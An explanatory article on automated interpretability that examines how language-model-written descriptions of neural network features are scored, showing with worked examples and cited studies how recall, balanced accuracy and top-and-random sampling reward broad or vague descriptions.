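# Scoring explanations of neural network features without rewarding vague ones

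## What is an explanation of a feature, and how is it scored?

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in plain words, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. A large language model computes many intermediate numbers between reading text and producing it, and nobody gave those numbers a meaning in advance. Researchers would like a short description of each part, such as "responds to court cases" or "responds to closing brackets". There can be millions of parts, so one model writes the descriptions and another helps grade them. People use the grades to decide which descriptions to trust, but some common grading methods give overly high scores to descriptions so vague that little could count against them.

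### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that part of a network computes for a given input. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute new activations at each one. A neuron is the smallest part with its own activation, a single number per token. Neurons are hard to describe one at a time because many respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, tested in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. It could do so by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of neurons.

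A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes a list of activations x from one layer and computes a list of coefficients, usually a much longer one: c = ReLU(Mx + b). Training sets M and b, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the original list as a weighted sum of directions, x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, and training minimises

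‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero on any one token. α sets the balance between the two terms. Some autoencoders in current use have 131,000 directions, with fewer than 60 active at a time.

Each direction is a feature, and its coefficient is the feature's activation. A single neuron can also count as a feature, since scoring needs only one number to predict. A feature "fires" when that number is high, and many papers count anything above zero. Features depend on the training run as well as the network. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 47 of the 50 most important features in one set for GPT-2 had no match when they trained again. They traced the problem to a few unusually large activations and could largely correct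 it.

In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source tools for this work, gave the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A good description would include all of those conditions. "The word 'stop'" would be too broad, because the feature does not fire on "please stop", and "'stop' after 'don't'" would be too narrow, because it leaves out "won't".

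### The explain-and-predict procedure

In May 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced the standard procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). They had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the much older GPT-2 and then grade its own descriptions. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

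Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a later version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a network and its sparse autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it fired, marked the firing tokens, and gave the snippets to an explainer, the person or model that writes the description. Their explainer was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. For one feature, the snippets included "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Llama described the feature as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", which often indicate a return, a reversal or a shift in position, state or context.

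Snippets on which the feature fires most strongly tend to yield short, narrow descriptions that miss its weaker firings. Snippets from the whole range of firing strengths yield broader descriptions, which are sometimes far too broad.

In the third step, a reader, which can be a person or a model, sees only the description and some new passages, and predicts how the feature behaves on those passages. (Papers often call the reader the simulator or the scorer.) In the last step, the researchers compare the predictions with the true activations and give the description a high score if the predictions are good.

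Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call a feature's description a hypothesis in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies. They consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on hand-picked examples of the feature firing. Correct predictions on unseen passages are stronger evidence, and the strongest evidence comes from tests with hard negatives, which are items that resemble the ones that activate the feature but don't activate it. "Please stop" is a hard negative for the "stop" feature, but a sentence about rainfall is too different to be one.

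### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The reader's task comes in three common forms. In *simulation*, the original form from Bills and colleagues, the reader predicts the feature's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values. When Cunningham and colleagues applied it to sparse autoencoders, they rescaled activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, had GPT-4 write each description from five passages, and had GPT-3.5 predict the values on ten others. The description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55.

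In *detection*, the reader judges only whether a whole passage makes the feature fire. The reader sees a handful of passages in random order and answers 1 or 0 for each. Paulo and colleagues count about 17,000 input tokens for a hundred passages, compared with 105,000 for the more efficient way of running simulation. Detection is also more forgiving, because the reader doesn't have to find the exact token.

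*Fuzzing* marks some of the tokens in a passage and tests whether the explanation can be used to tell if the feature fired on them. In the first version, EleutherAI used only passages in which the feature fired, and marked the wrong tokens in two out of every seven. Other versions put the false marks in passages where the feature doesn't fire.

The same description can score very differently on the three tests. Paulo and colleagues report a feature that fires on words like "is", which their explainer described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, where guessing scores about 0.5. It is good enough for recognising a marked "is", but not for predicting which sentences will activate the feature, because nearly every English sentence has such a verb. The description of another feature, for web links with query parameters,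 scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The reader could tell a marked link from other marked text, but not which part of the link mattered.

Versions of all three tests are still in use. Papers and benchmarks compare autoencoders and explainers by these scores, according to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026). Chen examined four public sources of test data, including delphi (the code library that Paulo and colleagues released) and Neuronpedia (a website that hosts features and their descriptions). Others have adapted the tests. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a variant of fuzzing in which the reader sorts documents into bands by how strongly the feature fires. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) show the reader three passages with low, medium and high activation and count how often it ranks all three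 correctly. Random guessing would get all three right one time in six.

### From predictions to a score

All standard measures of yes-or-no predictions are calculated from four counts. True positives (TP) are items where the reader predicts firing and the feature fires. False positives (FP) are items where the reader predicts firing but the feature does not fire. False negatives (FN) are items where the feature fires but the reader predicts it won't, and true negatives (TN) are items where the reader correctly predicts no firing.

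In an invented test set of 1,000 passages, the "stop" feature fires on 10 passages, all among the 40 that contain the word "stop". A reader given only the broad description "the word 'stop'" predicts firing on all 40, which gives 10 true positives, 30 false positives, 0 false negatives and 960 true negatives.

| Measure | In words | Formula | "The word 'stop'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of firings that the reader predicted | TP / (TP + FN) | 1.00 |
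| Precision | Share of predicted firings that were real | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.25 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.40 |
| Intersection over union | Overlap between predicted and real firings, as a share of everything in either group | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that were right | (TP + TN) / all items | 0.97 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the success rates on firing and non-firing items | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.98 |
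| Correlation | How closely predictions and activations rise and fall together | see below | 0.49 |

The same predictions can score anywhere from 0.25 to 1.00 depending on the measure, and some measures systematically favour broad descriptions. Accuracy has an even more obvious flaw on rare features, since a reader who never predicts firing would score 0.99 on this test set. Many authors therefore prefer balanced accuracy, on which the same reader scores 0.5. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) still uses plain accuracy as its detection score.

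F1 and intersection over union always rank descriptions in the same order, since F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which puts 19 existing evaluation methods into one notation, points out that some authors treat the description as the truth and the feature as the prediction, which swaps precision and recall. The table treats the feature as the truth, as most work on language models does.

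Correlation, in the usual form named after Karl Pearson, can use the actual size of each activation. With true activations aᵢ, predictions pᵢ, and means ā and p̄,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²].

The score r ranges from −1 to 1. For simulation, the sums are taken over all tokens in all passages together. Chen notes that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves r unchanged. So a reader can be badly wrong about how strongly the feature fires and still get a perfect score, as long as the pattern is right. The other measures ignore strength and need a cut-off for what counts as firing. Some papers count any activation above zero, and others count only a top slice, such as the highest 5%.

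All of these numbers depend on which passages go into the test. Features fire rarely. In the sample that Paulo and colleagues used, most fired on less than 0.1% of the text. If a feature fires in one passage per thousand, ten passages drawn at random will contain no firings about 99% of the time. Zhang and Wang point out that on a test set without firings, a wrong description looks perfect as long as the reader keeps answering "does not fire".

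The usual remedy is *top-and-random sampling*. The tester takes some passages from those on which the feature fires most strongly and draws the rest at random. Cunningham and colleagues used five of each, 640 tokens in all, and Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that the original GPT-4 scores used the same split. The mixture guarantees some firings to predict, but it differs greatly from ordinary text, because half the passages are ones on which the feature fires most strongly. The random half will also seldom contain a hard negative. Cunningham and colleagues thought random passages were preferable if the sample was large enough, and their scores fell significantly when they used only random passages.

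### Three ways to be vague

Researchers complain of "vague" descriptions, but the word covers three different faults. The "stop" feature can illustrate each of them with an invented description.

A *broad* description covers many inputs on which the feature does not fire. For example, "words about ending or halting something" wrongly includes "quit", "cease" and every plain "stop". The description is clear, though, and anyone who tests it on "please quit" will find the error. A test misses such errors only if it leaves out these inputs.

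A *hedged* description has so many qualifications that hardly any result would count against it, such as "often the word 'stop', though sometimes other words, in various contexts". "Often" allows for the feature not firing on "stop", and "other words" allows for it firing on "bicycle". Better test items do not help much. In yes-or-no tests, the reader has to answer 1 or 0, so they will ignore the "often" and guess, and the hedge doesn't lower the description's score.

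A description is *ambiguous* if different readers interpret it differently. "'Stop' in a negative sentence" could mean a sentence with "not" in it or an unpleasant one. Under the first reading, the feature should fire on "they won't stop smiling" but not on "stop, you're hurting me"; under the second, the reverse. Both readings are specific, and the first is nearly right, so the score depends on which one the reader picks. Huang and colleagues remark that explanations "often need their own explanations". Even with a description as simple as "years between 2000 and 2003", they had to decide whether to include 2000 and 2003.

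Real descriptions can be both broad and hedged. One from Paulo and colleagues covers proper and common nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", and qualifies this with "often", "sometimes" and "varied applications and contexts". It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing. Some groups now use instructions to screen for such faults. For example, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a judging model to be wary of vague explanations such as "things", "terms" or "important words". This catches the crudest cases, but an explanation such as "the word 'stop'" would still pass.

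### What people do with the descriptions

Researchers use features to work out which parts of a network contributed to an output, trace how those parts feed into one another, and change a model's behaviour by turning a feature up or down. In each case they rely on the description to know what a feature represents. Huang and colleagues list assessing safety, detecting bias and editing models among the possible uses, and OpenAI hoped such work might eventually show whether a model is being dishonest. Some newer methods describe a whole list of activations in free text.

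A wrong description with a high score can mislead all of these people. For example, an auditor might trust the description "the word 'stop'" and see that the feature did not fire when a user wrote "please stop". The auditor may then conclude that the model did not detect the request, when the feature never tracked such requests.

Researchers also use the scores to filter features and compare whole autoencoders. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for example, keeps only features that score above 0.7 before it analyses the wording of their descriptions. Paulo and colleagues propose using the scores as a feedback signal for training better explainers, but if vague descriptions score well, this training would reward explainers for writing them.

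## Which scores favour broad descriptions, and why?

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 test passages, and there are four candidate descriptions of it. (All figures in this example are invented.) An empty description, "some text", covers all 10,000 passages. A broad one covers 500, including all 100 on which the feature fires. A specific one covers 95, and the feature fires on 90 of them. A narrow one covers 40, and the feature fires on every one. If the reader predicts firing wherever the description applies, the scores come out like this:

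| Measure | Empty | Broad | Specific | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 100 | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| False positives | 9,900 | 400 | 5 | 0 |
| Recall | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| Balanced accuracy, AUC | 0.500 | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.700 |
| Precision | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | undefined | 0.600 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| Mean activation difference | undefined | 0.200 | 0.946 | 0.994 |
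| Accuracy | 0.010 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| F1 | 0.020 | 0.333 | 0.923 | 0.571 |
| Intersection over union | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.857 | 0.400 |
| Correlation | undefined | 0.438 | 0.923 | 0.631 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.100 | 0.447 | 0.923 | 0.632 |
| AUPRC | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.854 | 0.406 |

AUC is the chance that a random passage where the feature fires gets a higher prediction than a random passage where it doesn't, with ties counting half. For yes-or-no predictions, it equals balanced accuracy. Inverse balanced accuracy is balanced accuracy with the roles of feature and description swapped. Mean activation difference is the average activation on the passages the description covers minus the average on the rest, with each firing counted as 1. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over the different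 levels of recall.

The feature does not fire on four in five of the passages that the broad description covers, compared with about one in twenty for the specific description. Balanced accuracy is nevertheless higher for the broad description (0.980 against 0.950), while F1 is higher for the specific one (0.92 against 0.33). Recall is perfect even for the description "some text". Precision has the opposite flaw, since it is highest for the narrow description, which misses most of the firings.

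Balanced accuracy favours the broad description here because half of the score depends on the 100 firing passages and half on the 9,900 others, so one extra hit raises the score as much as 99 false alarms lower it. The broad description has ten more hits than the specific one, enough to offset 990 extra false alarms, and it has only 395 extra. It would still score higher if it covered 1,094 passages, about eleven times as many as the feature fires on.

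### Eighteen metrics, one formula

Papers choose among these metrics with little justification. To compare them, Oikarinen and colleagues wrote each evaluation as a function s(a, c) of two lists, where a holds the feature's activation on every test input and c holds the probability that the description applies to each input. These probabilities, or labels, can come from a dataset, human raters or a language model, and the inputs can be whole passages, single tokens or pixels. Given the same two lists, evaluations differ only in s, and the researchers tested 18 versions of it.

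For neurons in image models, perhaps the most common test is to show people the images that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. This measures recall. The result doesn't depend on what else the description covers, so "an image" would pass.

Their motivating example is a neuron that fires only on pets. The test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

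| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"Pet" ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" and "cat" on precision. Only intersection over union ranks "pet" above all three.

The notation represents a description only by the inputs it covers, so it is better suited to studying broad and narrow descriptions than hedged ones.

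### Removing labels and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests that don't require knowing what any concept means. Both damage the labels of a correct description. The Missing Labels Test switches off each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test switches on random other labels until there are about twice as many positives, which imitates one that is too broad. A usable metric should score the damaged labels lower in both tests.

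They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons on which the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if that happened on more than 90% of neurons in both tests. They ran the tests on real neurons in eight settings, six with image models and two with GPT-2, and also on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. These are the averages for real neurons:

| Metric | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels | Verdict |
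|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Favours broad |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Favours broad |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Favours broad |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Favours broad |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Favours narrow |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | Favours narrow |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Favours narrow |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails both |
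| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fails both |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

Of the other four, the inverse AUC favours narrow descriptions, rank correlation on a top-and-random sample fails, and two metrics have mixed results. Precision's 45.7% is close to chance because removing labels at random leaves precision the same on average, so it falls about as often as it rises.

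The results vary widely between settings. When labels were added, balanced accuracy fell for every neuron in the two settings that used bird photographs, but for fewer than 10% of neurons in the two GPT-2 settings. AUC fell for 44% and 49% of neurons in the GPT-2 settings. The language-model results, which matter most for explanations of features, are therefore much worse than the averages in the table suggest. When labels were removed, F1 and intersection over union fell for only 57% of neurons in one setting, the output neurons of a scene classifier. Correlation fell for at least 97% of neurons in every setting.

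Real broad descriptions usually cover related things, rather than the right inputs plus a random scattering of others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the Extra Labels Test on 1,000 image classes, replacing each class with the smallest category above it in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They call the results essentially identical, and the same metrics do pass and fail. But balanced accuracy's figure rose from 0% with random labels to 65% with real categories, probably because a real category can be much more than twice as large as one of its members. In a separate check on an image model, tripling the labels instead of doubling them raised the figure from 24% to 64%. Balanced accuracy therefore seems to penalise very broad descriptions but not moderately broad ones.

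### Rarity

The results for the bird photographs and GPT-2 differ so much because the neurons fire at different frequencies. Every concept in the bird settings appears in at least 5% of the images, while most of the tokens that the GPT-2 neurons predict are far rarer.

The effect is easy to derive for a perfect description of a feature that fires on a share γ of inputs. Doubling the labels adds false alarms on another share γ of inputs. These are spread over the 1 − γ of inputs on which the feature is silent, so the false-alarm rate becomes γ / (1 − γ). Balanced accuracy loses half of that:

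loss in balanced accuracy = γ / (2(1 − γ)).

For a feature that fires on one input in ten, the loss is 0.056. At one in a hundred it is 0.005, and at one in a thousand it is 0.0005, too small to count in the test. With ordinary accuracy the loss is γ, which is also negligible for rare features. F1, however, falls from 1 to 2γ / (2γ + γ) = 2/3, whatever γ is.

The bias towards narrow descriptions has the same cause. Inverse balanced accuracy and the mean activation difference count the firings that a description misses among all the inputs it does not cover. When the feature is rare, this group is so large that the missed firings barely affect the score, even if they are half of all firings. In the 10,000-passage example, the narrow description misses 60 firings, but they are only 0.6% of the 9,960 passages it leaves out.

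F1 and intersection over union don't reward broad descriptions for true negatives, because true negatives don't appear in their formulas. They compare false alarms with hits, so the amount of irrelevant text doesn't affect them. Correlation does include true negatives, but for rare features and yes-or-no predictions it is close to √(precision × recall), which equals the cosine similarity. For the broad description in the example, the cosine similarity is 0.447 and the correlation is 0.438.

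Features from sparse autoencoders are an extreme case. Paulo and colleagues put the firing contexts at less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for each feature. At that rate, balanced accuracy treats one extra hit as worth about 10,000 false alarms. An auditor who must not miss a single firing, and can easily check false alarms, may want the broad description. But the auditor should set the relative weight of misses and false alarms according to how much each matters, whereas balanced accuracy sets it according to how rare the feature is.

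### Why the sample matters as much as the formula

Correlation passes both tests when the sample represents all the inputs. It failed the Extra Labels Test when Oikarinen and colleagues used top-and-random sampling, with 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 chosen at random.

In the 10,000-passage example, sampling 50 firing and 50 non-firing passages reverses the ranking of the two descriptions. The broad description covers about 4% of non-firing passages, so it will produce about two false alarms among the 50 sampled. The specific description will typically miss five of the 50 firing passages and produce no false alarms. The correlation is now 0.96 for the broad description and 0.90 for the specific one, compared with 0.44 and 0.92 on all 10,000 passages.

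F1 also favours the broad description, giving it 0.98 on the same 100 passages and the specific one 0.95. Sampling has removed nearly all the false alarms, so no metric calculated from these passages can account for them. A metric that passes the two tests is therefore reliable only if the sample keeps the real proportions or the score is corrected for the difference.

Many evaluations use top-and-random sampling. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that it biases simulation scores, and say they use it because of cost. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) remark in *FADE*, a set of four tests for descriptions, that simulation scoring tends to favour broad, high-level explanations. Detection scores have the same problem. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) compute detection and fuzzing as balanced accuracy in *Semantic Regexes*, and note that a slightly broad description can score as well as an ideal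 one.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a small sample with easy negatives. The reader sees ten texts, five on which the feature fires and five random ones, and the score is plain accuracy. On an evenly split sample, accuracy is expected to equal balanced accuracy, so the arithmetic above applies. With five firing and five non-firing passages, the broad description from the example would get a perfect score about 81% of the time, and the specific description about 58% of the time.

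The other is *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which scores detection as AUC, with the most strongly activating passages as positives and random passages as negatives. It tests how much scores change when a researcher switches the text collection, the sample, the explainer or the wording of the description. Detection was the most stable of the four metrics tested. As the paper acknowledges, this measures reliability and not validity, so a score could do well on the test and still favour broad descriptions.

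Researchers can correct for an uneven sample by weighting. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) show raters the images most informative for estimating the correlation, then weight each image by how common such images are overall relative to how often they appear in the sample. This method, called importance sampling, needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for a similar error. An image model that takes little compute to run helped them guess which images fit the description, but choosing by activation alone also beat random sampling by a wide margin.

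In the sample of 100 passages, each of the 50 firing passages stands for 2 passages in the full set, and each of the other 50 stands for 198. With these weights, the correlations become 0.44 for the broad description and 0.95 for the specific one, which restores the right order and comes close to the true values. The estimate is still rough, because the broad description's score depends on two false alarms with a weight of 198 each. The score would have been 0.57 with one false alarm in the sample and 0.37 with three. Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise unless the sample contains plenty of passages that the description wrongly covers.

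### Neurons whose function is known

Passing the label tests is a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues note. They also compared the metrics more directly, using neurons whose function is known. In an image classifier, for example, each neuron in the final layer represents one class, so the correct description is the class name. They paired every neuron with every candidate description, scored all the pairs, and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairs above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores close to 0.

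Correlation had the highest average over ten settings, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and intersection over union, both at 0.81. Correlation dropped to 0.66 on a top-and-random sample, slightly below recall at 0.67. Rank correlation averaged 0.09.

Balanced accuracy got 0.80, which is hardly worse than F1. That looks like a point in its favour, but the average mixes two kinds of test. With 1,000 ordinary image classes as the candidates, almost any metric works, because the wrong descriptions are things like "teapot" for a lizard neuron. In one such setting, recall, balanced accuracy and F1 all scored 0.999, and correlation on a top-and-random sample scored about the same. When 400 broader categories, and neurons for them, joined the same test, the scores separated:

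| Metric | 1,000 classes only | With 400 broader categories added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 0.999 | 0.437 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.999 | 0.746 |
| F1 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 1.000 | 0.940 |

A metric can look excellent when the rival descriptions are about unrelated things, but it may still be useless for choosing between "lizard" and the broader "reptile".

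Cosine similarity did well here, but it is sensitive to a constant shift in activations. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons, its ranking fell almost to zero, while the other metrics did not change. This constant has no functional meaning, since the next layer can absorb it. The researchers recommend correlation instead. They also warn that neurons in a final layer may differ from those inside a network, so the exact order of the metrics deserves less weight than the results of the label tests.

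Several features in a network often receive the same description, and *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) contains a short proof that detection scoring cannot reveal this. Two features that fire on the same test items and have the same description must get the same score, since the score depends on nothing else. The proof covers only features that behave identically on the test set, which is a strong condition. When features share a description but fire on different items, detection scoring may expose the problem, depending on the sample. Suppose five features each respond to a different colour, and all are described as "colour words". On a representative sample, each description would have a precision of around 0.2 and a low F1. On a sample with random negatives, other colours would rarely appear, so all five descriptions would score well.

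### Tests that favour narrow descriptions

In some tests, a language model instead writes new passages that fit the description, and researchers check whether the feature fires on them. The "clarity" score in FADE (Puri et al.) compares activations on these passages with activations on random natural text. The score is |2·AUC − 1|, so 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

The clarity score works well against broad descriptions. For example, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" was described as "belt". When a model is asked for passages about belts, it writes about clothing, the feature does not activate, and clarity is low. The same description scored high on two tests that use natural text, in which a model rates how well existing passages fit the description.

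Scores based on generated passages do not penalize a description for being too narrow. In the 10,000-passage example, a model given the narrow description would write passages like the 40 the description covers, and the feature would fire on all of them. The test would miss the 60 firings that the description leaves out. Boggust and colleagues likewise say that clarity rewards descriptions that are ideal or slightly too narrow.

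Oikarinen and colleagues trace the bias to the labels. The evaluator counts the generated passages as fitting the description and all the natural ones as not fitting. Some natural passages will fit it too, so the labels are incomplete, as in the Missing Labels Test. To avoid penalising good descriptions, evaluators choose metrics on which missing labels have little effect, such as the mean activation difference. But these metrics also do little to penalise descriptions that are too narrow.

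The obvious remedy is to combine the two kinds of test. Huang and colleagues measured precision on generated passages and recall on natural ones, and merged the two into an F1 score. Oikarinen and colleagues tried other pairs, taking the harmonic mean of a metric that favours broad descriptions and one that favours narrow ones. Most of these pairs, including balanced accuracy with its inverse, passed both label tests. Precision on generated text is still an approximation, because the passages a model generates about belts may differ from those in ordinary writing. The generated sets are also often tiny; Puri and colleagues mention 5 to 20 samples as typical.

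### Claims about how strongly a feature fires

Yes-or-no metrics ignore how strongly a feature fires, so they also give no credit for correctly describing when it fires strongly and when only weakly.

Zhang and Wang tested this with 80 synthetic features, so they knew the right answer. Each feature had three levels, which were high, middle and zero. They gave each feature two descriptions of similar length that named the same triggers and differed only in which trigger they said produced the stronger activation. For example, a feature might fire strongly on "furious" and weakly on "annoyed", with one description stating this correctly and the other reversing it. They then used every scoring method to rate both descriptions on the same 18 sets of three passages.

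The paper's own method, in which the reader ranks three passages by activation, scored the correct description above the reversed one for all 80 features. Predicting the activation on a numerical scale did so for 67, and the yes-or-no methods, including a version of fuzzing, did so for at most 22. Both descriptions predict the same firings, so the yes-or-no methods should mostly produce ties, and their success rates should be near 50% if a tie counts as half a success. Yes-or-no detection was close, at 58%. Two others were at 31% and 24%, so they scored the reversed description higher more often than the correct one.

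Whether a score should reflect how strongly a feature fires depends on what people want from a description. Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should work as a yes-or-no classifier of whether the feature fires. A feature is inactive nearly all the time, so predicting its average strength when it fires and zero otherwise could account for most of its variation. This is a reasonable defence of ignoring strength when the aim is to find firings, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to know why a feature fired twice as strongly on one sentence as on another.

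The synthetic test also suits the ranking method particularly well because the two descriptions differ only in the order of strengths, which is what ranking measures. The test does not measure breadth. Each question contains only one passage with low activation, and if that passage comes from ordinary text, the broad description in the 10,000-passage example would wrongly cover it about once in 25 questions.

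## Do high scores show that published explanations are good?

By the arithmetic so far, broad explanations should score well on the usual test sets. Several groups have now checked the explanations people actually use by testing them on new text, scoring test items without reading the explanation, and running the whole procedure on untrained networks. They found broad explanations with high scores, but also faults that have little to do with breadth and need different fixes.

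### High-scoring explanations on new sentences

Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's 2023 release. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else. To test whether the neuron fires on everything described, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To test whether it fires on anything else, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

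Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. So about a third of the words that fitted an explanation did not make the neuron fire, and half of the firings were on words that did not fit the explanation. The table shows the mean F1, first for single neurons and then for groups of neurons with similar explanations. A probe is a weighted sum of activations with a cut-off, fitted to predict the described concept.

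| Neurons tested against the explanation | One neuron | One, with probe | Four, with probe | Sixteen, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by their explanations | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Chosen at random | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The explanations clearly carry some information, since a random neuron scores zero. With sixteen neurons and a probe, though, random neurons do almost as well. Among the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. That correlation covers only scores between 0.8 and 1, a range narrow enough to make a weak relation hard to detect.

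The false alarms are a case where the score doesn't penalize an explanation for being too broad. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The original score used five top-activating passages and five random ones, so the error shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, about one test in 200 will catch the error.

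The missed firings have other causes. In a hand check of 100 explanations that missed firings, at least six neurons also fired on the opposite of what the explanation described, such as "above" for a neuron explained by "below". Most of the others also fired on something unrelated, which is common in neurons. One explanation, "days of the week", was both too broad and too narrow. The neuron fired on days only when they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on".

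OpenAI's claim was narrower than the one Huang and colleagues tested. OpenAI said that a score above 0.8 meant the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. This difference explains some of the low recall but not the low precision, because a higher activation threshold could only lower precision further.

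Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help find neurons that matter to the model's output. They ran GPT-2 on one prompt while copying in the activations of selected neurons from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed to match. For example, if the first prompt is "The year after 2023 is", copying in activations from a prompt about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the output no more than random neurons did. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept did far better. This is a separate problem, because even an exact account of when a neuron fires may not explain how it affects the output.

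Vague wording was also a problem. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's set contain the phrase "related to". The explanation "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover pizza ingredients, all Italian food, or both.

### Explanations too loose to trigger their feature

Most later work describes sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, partly to avoid the unrelated firings. Puri and colleagues compared the two on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using 1,000 randomly chosen neurons or features in each test. Their clarity score, as before, tests whether passages written from the description activate the feature. Two other scores use existing passages that a language model has rated for how well they fit the description. *Responsiveness* is high if fitting passages activate the feature more than other passages do. *Purity* is high if the strongest activations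 fall on fitting passages. It is the area under the precision-recall curve when the activation is used to predict the rating.

| What is described | Author of the descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Features, 16,000 in the autoencoder | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Features, 16,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
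| Features, 65,000 | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Features, 65,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Features scored higher than neurons on existing text but lower on passages written to match their descriptions. Puri and colleagues traced the gap to a cluster of features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. The descriptions of these features come close to the right concept but are not precise enough for passages written from them to activate the feature. This is the study's most direct evidence that loose descriptions score well on tests that use existing text.

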